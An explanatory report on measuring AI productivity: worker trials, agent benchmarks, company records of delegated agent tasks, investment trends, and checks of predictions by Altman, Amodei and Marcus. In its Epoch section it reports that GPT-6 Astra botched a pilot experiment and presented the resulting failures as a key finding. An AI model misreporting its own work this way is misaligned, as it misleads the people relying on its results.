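Most of these experiments tested tools that help a person with each step. An agent does the whole job while a person supervises, so trials of agents would need to measure how well people supervise.

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a trial of an AI customer-service agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while it talked to customers by itself. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. The workers could take over at any point, and monitoring software passed a chat to them when it detected trouble.

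Chats got shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But they gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat that the AI agent handled. When a chat went to a human because the problem was beyond the agent, the human usually rescued it. When it went to a human because the customer was already angry, the human was less successful and made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Pay may partly explain this, since the company's quality bonus applied to the chats that only humans could handle, while pay for the standard chats depended on volume.

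Workers with the agent also switched away from their other chats less often, and those chats improved. Across all chats, service was faster, with no material change in quality. A trial that measured only the agent's own chats would have missed the improvement in the others.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured what people learn about work that an agent does for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a large effect in studies of this kind. When everyone had to extend their game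 with only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

Everyone in this trial used AI, so it compares two ways of using a model. The support workers at the software company seem to have had the opposite experience. During outages of their AI assistant, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Outages were rare and the estimate is noisy, but it makes sense that people learn more from a suggestion they have to read and send than from code that an agent has already put in place.

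The largest study of coding agents at work isn't randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft's engineers from January to April 2026, after the company offered them Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who started using the tools in early January had 24% more pull requests accepted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than predicted from the output of colleagues who never used the tools. The gain lasted through April, whereas the gain in an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects faded within three months.

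The engineers already had AI help in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools. But the engineers chose to adopt the agents, and might have planned a busy spring anyway. The researchers tested for an effect as if the tools had arrived the previous October, and found none. This rules out some lasting differences between the groups, but not a new project that began in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the two tools.

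### Who gains most, and what happens to quality

| Study | Tool | Speed or output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 assistant for support staff | 15% more problems resolved an hour | About the same on average |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 40% less time | 18% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe launch | GPT-4 | About 25% less time | About 32% higher |
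| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, choice of brand | GPT-4 | 18% to 30% less time | 13 to 24 points fewer correct |
| Becker and colleagues | Early-2025 coding tools | 19% more time | Similar |
| Wang and colleagues | Customer-service agent | Shorter chats | Lower ratings for the agent's kind of chat, little change overall |
| Balepur and colleagues | Coding agent instead of a chatbot | First task finished sooner | Better first version, less understanding |
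| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Coding agents | 24% more accepted pull requests | Not measured |

Less skilled workers often gain the most. Among the support staff, the bottom fifth by skill resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. Among the consultants planning a shoe launch, the weaker half improved more, though the stronger half improved too.

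In the writing trial, the correlation between a person's grades on the two pieces was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. The correlation would fall like this if most people handed in the same model's work, so the smaller gap between weak and strong writers' grades doesn't mean that the weak writers had learned to write better.

Who benefits from AI also depends on whether they can use its output as it stands. A worker can send a customer an AI-written reply unchanged, but a business owner has to judge which advice to follow. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which stronger performers benefited from AI advice and weaker ones tended to do worse. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than engineers in the middle, so the gains did not simply rise or fall with skill.

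If AI mainly raises people's performance towards the model's own level, better models should start to help people who are more skilled. METR's original developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, which is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only ten people and the interval is wide.

Time saved is a poor guide to quality. The consultants saved time both on the task where GPT-4 improved their work and on the one where it misled them. Suppose our shop manager asks for a report on which product line to expand, and it arrives in three-quarters of the usual time and reads better than usual. GPT-4 could have improved the analysis or misled the writer, and the manager would have to check the report against the sales figures and customer interviews to find out which.

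### Feeling faster and being faster

After METR's first trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut the time they spent on tasks by 20%, but it had actually increased that time by 19%. A task that took them 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, rather than the roughly 149 minutes implied by their estimate.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But a person can do a task for the first time only once, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

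People judge some effects of these tools correctly. The students with the coding agent correctly said that they understood their code less well. They preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy. Continued use is therefore good evidence that people like a tool, but it doesn't show how much more they get done.

The gap affects every survey that asks users how much time AI saves them. In a survey METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. None of the trials above measured a speedup that large. Respondents put the rise in the value of their work much lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

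An estimate of three times may not be absurd for someone running several agents at once in 2026, since the trials either tested weaker tools or couldn't time that kind of work. But the same respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the people were different and value isn't the same as speed. Subtracting METR's 39-point gap from a survey's estimates wouldn't correct them, because the gap comes from 16 developers using one generation of tools.

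### What the trials leave out

A trial usually measures only how long the task takes. If our shop manager's assistant drafts replies 40% faster but the manager still approves each one in the evening, customers may hear back no sooner. Workers can also spend the time saved on longer breaks or on replies nobody needed, so the figures in the table are not estimates of company-wide productivity.

Trials also tend to keep people in their existing jobs. A firm that trusted the tool might merge two roles or hire beginners for work that used to need experience. Such changes could be worth much more than the time saved on each task, or could go badly. Alibaba's trial did change the job, by turning workers into part-time supervisors, but it lasted only 17 days. The company gave the agent to all its workers the next day, so no control group was left for studying longer-term effects. *Generative AI in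 Action* (2026) describes a four-week test of an AI assistant with 5,940 newer workers earlier in 2024, after which Alibaba did the same.

Models change faster than researchers can publish, and this is the slowest problem to fix. By the time a trial large and careful enough to trust comes out, its readers have usually stopped using the tools it tested. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and the journal version of the study came out in March 2026. Alibaba's results took 21 months to appear. The best models' time horizons grew more than tenfold within a year of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in METR's first trial.

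## How AI performs on real jobs

Controlled trials measure what people gain from using AI, usually on tasks that researchers chose. Employers may also want to know whether AI can produce acceptable work on its own. The best evidence on this comes from jobs that someone needed or paid for, and models do much worse on many of these than their benchmark scores suggest.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

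GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. People in those occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks. Each calls for an ordinary work product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and many come with the files a worker would have. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5.

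A month later, the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and game development. AI agents got the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%.

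The same model, GPT-5, scored over 20 times higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. One reason is the size of the jobs. A GDPval task took an expert about seven hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer about 29. The kind of work also differs. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which language models handle fairly well, while many of the freelance projects end in a video, 3D model or audio. Our shop manager might get a decent memo on the slow checkout from GPT-5, but not a finished 30-second animated advertisement with the right product in every shot.

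The scoring also matters because GDPval graders compare a model's work with a human's. A grader can prefer a model's memo that needs corrections if the human's memo needs more, but a client who commissioned an advertisement can't use one that stops halfway.

OpenAI's reported GDPval scores rose from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A model exactly as good as the experts would score at least 50%, so by this measure OpenAI's models had overtaken them. The freelance figure of 2.5% describes the agents of autumn 2025, not those of late 2026. But in June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents still rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark.

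### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested more recent models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average, and Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

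A model could easily score 65% and still complete almost no jobs to a usable standard, just as it can get most tokens right but still fail on most whole answers. If a job had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time.

The mistakes were sometimes hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

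Epoch's average also leaves out some progress. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the team removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, the average will cover only the tasks that models can't yet do. Epoch's Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, but the attempt failed on every task.

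### How OpenAI measures its agents

OpenAI has far more data than any of these tests provides, because its researchers delegate work to coding agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company began to measure the results. An AI classifier examined the delegated tasks and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

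OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title, updated the method and the figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from those rates, made by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's time-horizon curve through the two points.

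| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. But the estimated length of task that agents finish 80% of the time hardly changed. These estimates are extrapolations, since they fall well below two hours, and small errors in the success rates would change them a lot.

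The classifier is another source of error. Nobody timed a person on these tasks, and an AI judge can mistake confident output for a correct result. Leaving out uncertain cases could matter even more. If researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can judge the outcome of only 60, a 46% success rate among those 60 means about 28 known successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be from 28% to 68%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably the ones agents are best at.

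"Without intervention" is a demanding standard. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once on over half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true only because the intern works under human direction. An agent that needs two corrections during a day's work is useful, but a person has to notice when to correct it.

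OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them. But a tool that fails half the time can still be worth having if failures are quick to spot and another attempt costs little.

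### When people delegate different work

OpenAI warned that the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any agent improving at either kind. Something like this could have happened, because the September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

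Success rates can also understate how much agents have improved, because people trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, since one three-hour job can be much harder than another. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unknown. Still, the success rate doubled within seven months in two length bands, so the agents themselves probably improved a good deal.

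### Records from Google and Anthropic

Google has started to publish similar data with its models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model Google released in October, concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. Naam derives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 80% success from Google's task data.

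Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on new AI systems by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, The Rundown AI reports. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The 26% is a share of all the work, and Claude could still need frequent help with the tasks it leads. Forecasters can't compare it with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the work people chose to delegate.

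### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who forecast the rise of cheap solar power early, argued in September against an imminent runaway in AI's ability to improve itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). In November, he used OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that time horizons on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real research.

METR's older tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models well, so Naam compared the companies' records with horizons estimated from Epoch AI's capability index (ECI). These estimates extend the past relationship between models' ECI scores and their METR horizons to newer models. The estimated horizon for the best model available on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

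Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratio of 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI. That is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation using OpenAI's October success rates, so Naam's estimate of how well the agents do at work is reasonable.

The 26.7-hour figure is harder to defend. Kinniment and colleagues tested models on METR's newer, harder tasks and found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. In METR's original results, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, METR's own measurements imply an 80% horizon of around five and a half hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times.

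Naam also gives ratios based on the ECI scores of the models behind each company's records, instead of the score of the best model anywhere. These ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are the better ones to quote. The gap is smaller still at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is 12 times the roughly 2.2 hours that OpenAI's records imply.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam's article discusses three criticisms, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The comparison with METR's measured horizons suggests that the ECI does exaggerate the gap, by a factor of about five in the most dramatic version, but a gap of 27 times remains without it. Naam also made the comparison with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI's future, and got ratios of 111 and 114. That comparison doesn't use the ECI either, but the scenario was a forecast and could have been wrong.

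Critics also point out that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible, whereas most of METR's tasks have a known solution. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is caused by a hardware fault, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Impossible tasks matter a lot at 80% success, because if they made up a fifth of the total, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%.

If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, success on the rest would be 54% in the shorter band and 41% in the longer one. The implied 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. That would roughly halve the gap, a big correction for a modest assumption, but a large gap would remain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. The people who built METR's main task set, quoted in Transformer, noted that workers "mostly attempt tasks they and their employer have very high confidence"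 of finishing. Research is an exception, though, and trying something takes less effort when an agent does the work.

The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam demands data from Anthropic, since the company hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's and had METR remove the most informative evidence. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on the same jobs in Epoch's test, which gives some reason to doubt a large lead. But that comparison covers only public models, and Anthropic's staff may have better ones.

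METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human time differently. METR's test on its own software showed that maintainers can be 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, and contractors supplied many of the human times behind METR's horizons. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a job that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour in OpenAI's records. Correcting for a difference of 5 to 18 times would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. Much of the gap could therefore come from the choice of human baseline, even if the agents do no worse at work than on METR's tests. Nobody can make this correction properly until OpenAI says whose time its classifier estimates.

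Horizons also vary with the kind of task. Tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen have had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software tasks. The 33-fold gap between a test suite and one company's daily work is smaller than that, so both measurements could be correct. But a forecaster can't assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to another.

### What makes real work harder

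A benchmark task has to state its goal precisely enough for a program to mark the result, but a person delegating a task at work may not know exactly what a good result would look like. Epoch's designer could see from old charts that they were all simple, but Fable 5.1 apparently missed this. It is also hard to improve models at such work through reinforcement learning, and Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example. OpenAI's researchers seem to have adapted to this, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what their agents wrote. In interviews for the November report, they still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

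Agents do worse when they lack context. METR designed its tasks to need relatively little background, so that outsiders could attempt them. Our shop manager knows that the refund column leaves out gift cards because of a decision three years ago, and an agent can't learn this from the spreadsheet. When the context is written down, agents can do very well. OpenAI's staff say agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has dropped its sessions to work on other improvements.

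Large existing programs are full of this kind of context. In a launch demonstration described in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left Google's model to look for ways to speed up one of the company's software frameworks. It worked for 11 hours on about 205,000 lines of code with nearly 17,000 automated tests. Google's engineers rejected four of its optimizations and accepted two, which cut the time to prepare a long session by about 40%.

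The value of this result depends on whether someone reviews the changes. Reviewing six changes takes much less time than finding them, so an engineer would be pleased to get two real improvements by morning. A company that installed all six without review would have installed four bad ones. Google also picked this example for a launch, so it is weak evidence of what happens on a typical night. The project also had nearly 17,000 tests, which made it unusually well equipped to catch a model's errors.

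Real work often needs higher reliability than a 50% horizon implies. METR's researchers acknowledge that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, while a mistake at work can spoil everything that depends on it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts that day.

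In OpenAI's October figures, success fell only from 46% to 35% when tasks became twice as long. On METR's original tests, doubling the length lowered success more around that level. If length matters less at work, agents must often fail for reasons unrelated to it, such as a missing fact or a misread request, which can also ruin a ten-minute job. This would explain why the gap between benchmarks and work is so much wider at 80% success than at 50%.

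### Is the gap closing?

Agents are getting much better at real work, but benchmark horizons are growing at least as fast. Newsroom America reports that the horizons on METR's chart double about every four months, which would mean about 3.4-fold growth in seven months. Between March and October, OpenAI's implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold and its 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. By these figures, the ratio of benchmark horizons to real-work horizons is growing, especially where reliability matters.

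AI can become more useful relative to people even as the ratio widens, because employers care about how many jobs an agent can finish. OpenAI's agents finished twice as large a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March, and Epoch has already handed part of its chart-making to AI. Work can change quickly as models meet the standard for one job after another, even while benchmark horizons get further ahead of performance on real jobs.

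The trend in the ratio is also uncertain. OpenAI's figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder problems as the year went on, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick jobs that suit agents. OpenAI could check by saving a few hundred real requests from one month, with the code and files as they were at the time, and giving them to each new model. Skilled people would have to do a sample of the same jobs, to replace the estimated times with measured ones and show how many of the jobs were possible.

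## What companies, vendors and sceptics expected

Companies had to decide how much to spend on AI long before anyone had measured how well agents do real jobs. After ChatGPT came out, many of them became far more ambitious, partly because starting an AI project had become much cheaper and easier.

### From one model per task to one general model

Before large language models, a company usually needed a separate AI model for each task. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict pneumonia. The hospital would train a model on the records of its own patients with and without the disease. The model might not work at a nearby hospital, and it couldn't do any other task.

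Dhar, a professor at New York University's business school, describes how each generation of AI removed one bottleneck but ran into another. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s needed engineers to turn specialists' knowledge into rules, which could take years. Machine learning replaced the rules with examples, but people had to label the examples and describe them in terms that a program could use. Someone had to look at an MRI scan, for instance, and record "large spots on the liver". Deep learning let programs work from the raw scan, but each program was still built for one job.

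Suppose our shop manager wants to sort complaints into five categories, such as deliveries, refunds and faulty products. Previously, staff would label perhaps 2,000 past complaints, which takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. A specialist then trained a model on them and connected it to the help desk. If the manager later wanted to separate late deliveries from lost ones, staff had to relabel the delivery complaints and the specialist had to retrain the model. With a general model, the manager lists the categories in a prompt, pastes in the complaints, and can add a category by editing a sentence in the prompt.

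This changes which projects are worth doing. If the old kind of model costs $20,000 to set up and sorting by hand costs 25 cents a complaint, the model pays for itself after 80,000 complaints, which would take a shop with 3,000 a year about 27 years. A general model that needs only $200 of the manager's time to set up pays for itself after about 800. Running it on 3,000 short complaints might take 600,000 tokens, including instructions, which would cost about $5 with Claude Fable 5.2 if it answers without long reasoning. The same job would have cost roughly $30 at GPT-3's 2020 prices, so the price per complaint wasn't the main obstacle even then.

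The manager still needs some labels to check how well the model sorts complaints, but checking 200 by hand takes less than two hours. If 180 of them are in the right category, the model's accuracy is about 90%, give or take four points.

The change was less sudden than Dhar's before-and-after picture suggests. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) reports that by 2019 large institutions were releasing pre-trained models such as BERT and GPT-2, and skilled users were adapting them to their own tasks with further training. Companies using these models didn't have to train one from scratch, but they still needed examples and someone who knew how to train models. Prompting made the further training unnecessary for many tasks, and the chat window let people with no technical training write the prompts.

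Executives could therefore try the technology on their own work, which had not been possible with the pneumonia model. Anyone could paste an awkward email into ChatGPT and read the response. These trials were probably more persuasive than they should have been. Suppose the shop manager tries ten complaints and the model sorts them all correctly. A model that is only 74% accurate would do that about one time in twenty, and it would get 780 of the year's 3,000 complaints wrong.

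Dhar argues that AI has become what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that spreads to many industries, keeps improving, and makes the industries that use it better at inventing things. Dhar thinks AI arguably meets the first condition already and will keep improving, but may take time to make other industries more inventive. Electricity was also a general-purpose technology, and its benefits took decades to arrive because factories had to replace their motors, change their layouts and retrain their workers. Growth was slower after electricity and computers arrived than in the decades just before. Executives who are right about the importance of AI could therefore still lose money if they expect returns too soon.

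Dhar also compares AI to electricity as a commodity. This ought to worry investors in the companies that sell AI, because competition tends to push a commodity's price down towards the cost of making it, so customers get most of the benefit. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, which is consistent with this, although the leading companies can charge more for their newest models.

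### What company AI had returned before 2022

The best-known corporate AI projects before 2022 had been disappointing. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to Watson, which IBM pitched as a revolution in medicine and later sold off in parts.

Marcus's other main example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously be better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. One reason was that the systems used mostly or only images, whereas a radiologist also reads the patient's history. Dhar's one-task models have the same weakness, since they are limited to what is in their own training data.

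Marcus checks Hinton's prediction by counting radiologists' jobs, but the prediction was about whether programs would read scans better than radiologists. A hospital might keep all its radiologists even if a program beat them at spotting tumours, because they also talk to doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility. The number of radiologists is therefore poor evidence about accuracy. Hinton was probably still wrong about accuracy, since Marcus reports a consensus that machine learning in radiology was harder than it looked.

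Some projects did raise productivity. The GPT-3 assistant that the American software company gave its support staff from 2020 raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15%. This figure measures output, and the financial return would also depend on what the assistant cost to build and run.

A few cases can't establish an average return. Marcus chose failures to support an argument, and economists are more likely to get data from a company whose project survived. But the cases suggest that a sensible executive in early 2022 might have expected good results from AI on narrow tasks with plenty of data, after a lot of specialized work, and a fair chance of an expensive failure on anything broader.

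### Spending and share prices

Companies' financial commitments are better evidence of what they expected than their public statements. An executive can mention AI on a call with investors without committing the company to anything, and a company can cut an AI budget before spending it, but a signed contract or an issued bond is harder to back out of.

By autumn 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had a $100 billion deal with OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it an opportunity to invest in what Nvidia believed would be "the next multitrillion hyperscale company" (a hyperscaler is a company with very large data centres, such as Amazon or Microsoft). OpenAI would pay Nvidia back from future revenue, share sales and borrowing. Nvidia was therefore investing in a customer whose ability to pay depended partly on other investors staying optimistic.

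Borrowing then grew quickly. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, puts AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion as of the start of October. This is more than the Bank's bond figure, probably because it covers more kinds of borrower.

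Bonds are better evidence of what borrowers expect than of what lenders expect. A bondholder gets the same repayment whether AI profits are good or spectacular, and most hyperscalers can repay from their other businesses. Even the borrowers needn't think success is likely. Suppose a $10 billion data centre will be worth $50 billion if demand for AI booms and nothing if it doesn't. Building it makes sense if the probability of a boom is above 20%, and a company that fears losing its market to a rival might build at a lower probability.

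Share prices depend more directly on expected profits. A simple formula for the value of a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate is

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payment, r is the annual return that investors demand and g is the growth rate. If D is $10 billion, r is 8% and g is 4%, the company is worth $250 billion. If investors raise their estimate of g to 5%, it is worth $333 billion, and if they lower it to 3%, it is worth $200 billion. Small changes in opinion about the distant future can therefore move prices a great deal while the technology stays the same.

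The Bank of England warned about these prices repeatedly. Fortune reported that in October 2025 the Bank said US shares looked especially expensive on backward-looking measures, such as price divided by average earnings over the past ten years. Such measures can mislead when profits are growing fast. A $40 share with average earnings of $1 looks very expensive, but less so if the company now earns $2. In December the Bank said valuations were "particularly stretched" for companies focused on AI, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

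Profits grew, and in July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed the rise in share prices partly to continuing good news about earnings, although prices had also become more stretched on some measures. Investors had therefore been right to expect some growth, though not necessarily right about how much. On 9 November the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that investors might be paying for gains that would come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

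The Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (2026), on 26 November, described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reported that share prices still looked high on some measures even after large falls, and depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits that people expected from AI.

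Companies in the Nasdaq index had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the previous week, according to Morningstar, before prices partly recovered. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the same week, and it scored higher than the best model of late October, so investors were not reacting to a halt in model improvement.

The largest commitments also came three years or more after ChatGPT. By then, investors had seen GPT-4, reasoning models and agents, so these sums are poor evidence of how much expectations jumped in the winter of 2022.

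### Four claims and what happened

Specific public predictions can be checked more directly than share prices. Of the four considered here, two come from people who sell AI and two from sceptics.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What would decide it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Use of agents at work, and the effect on output | True on use, too vague on output |
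| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing "90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | AI's share of new code | False in general, disputed for Anthropic |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be reaching the limits of scaling | None | Whether larger models keep improving at reasoning, truthfulness and common sense | Too vague to score, but wrong in its plainest sense |
| Reports in late 2024 | Language models have reached diminishing returns | None | How much the next models improved | Wrong about capability, unclear about pre-training |

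### Altman on agents

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 6 January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025).

The part of Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce came true, but it was an easy prediction. Companies began using coding agents widely in 2025. Alibaba's customer-service agent had been handling routine chats under human supervision since August 2024, so the first agents had arguably joined the workforce before Altman wrote.

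The claim about output is harder to judge because Altman didn't say how large a change would be material, or in how many companies. The best agent in the Remote Labor Index that October completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a client's standard. Microsoft's engineers got 24% more pull requests accepted after adopting coding agents, but those records begin in January 2026, just after the deadline. Even if agents caused the whole gain and pull requests measured output perfectly, a company where engineers did a tenth of the work would produce only about 2.4% more, which could be called either material or trivial.

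The word "may" also protects the claim. If no company had used an agent in 2025, Altman would still not have been wrong.

### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at a public event in Washington that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

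Amodei's prediction is much better than Altman's because it has a number and a short deadline, but it doesn't specify whose code it covers. If Amodei meant code in general, he was wrong. In January 2026, four months after the last possible deadline, Fortune (2026) put AI's share at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. The share had risen from almost nothing three years earlier, so he was right that it would grow but badly overestimated how fast.

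If Amodei meant only code at Anthropic, it is disputed whether his prediction came true. Fortune considered it largely true because the company said Claude had written almost all of a product called Claude Cowork. But one new product doesn't establish the share for a whole company, and this evidence came after the deadline. Redwood Research checked about seven months after the prediction, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and doubted that AI was writing 90% of the code even on the charitable reading that he meant only Anthropic.

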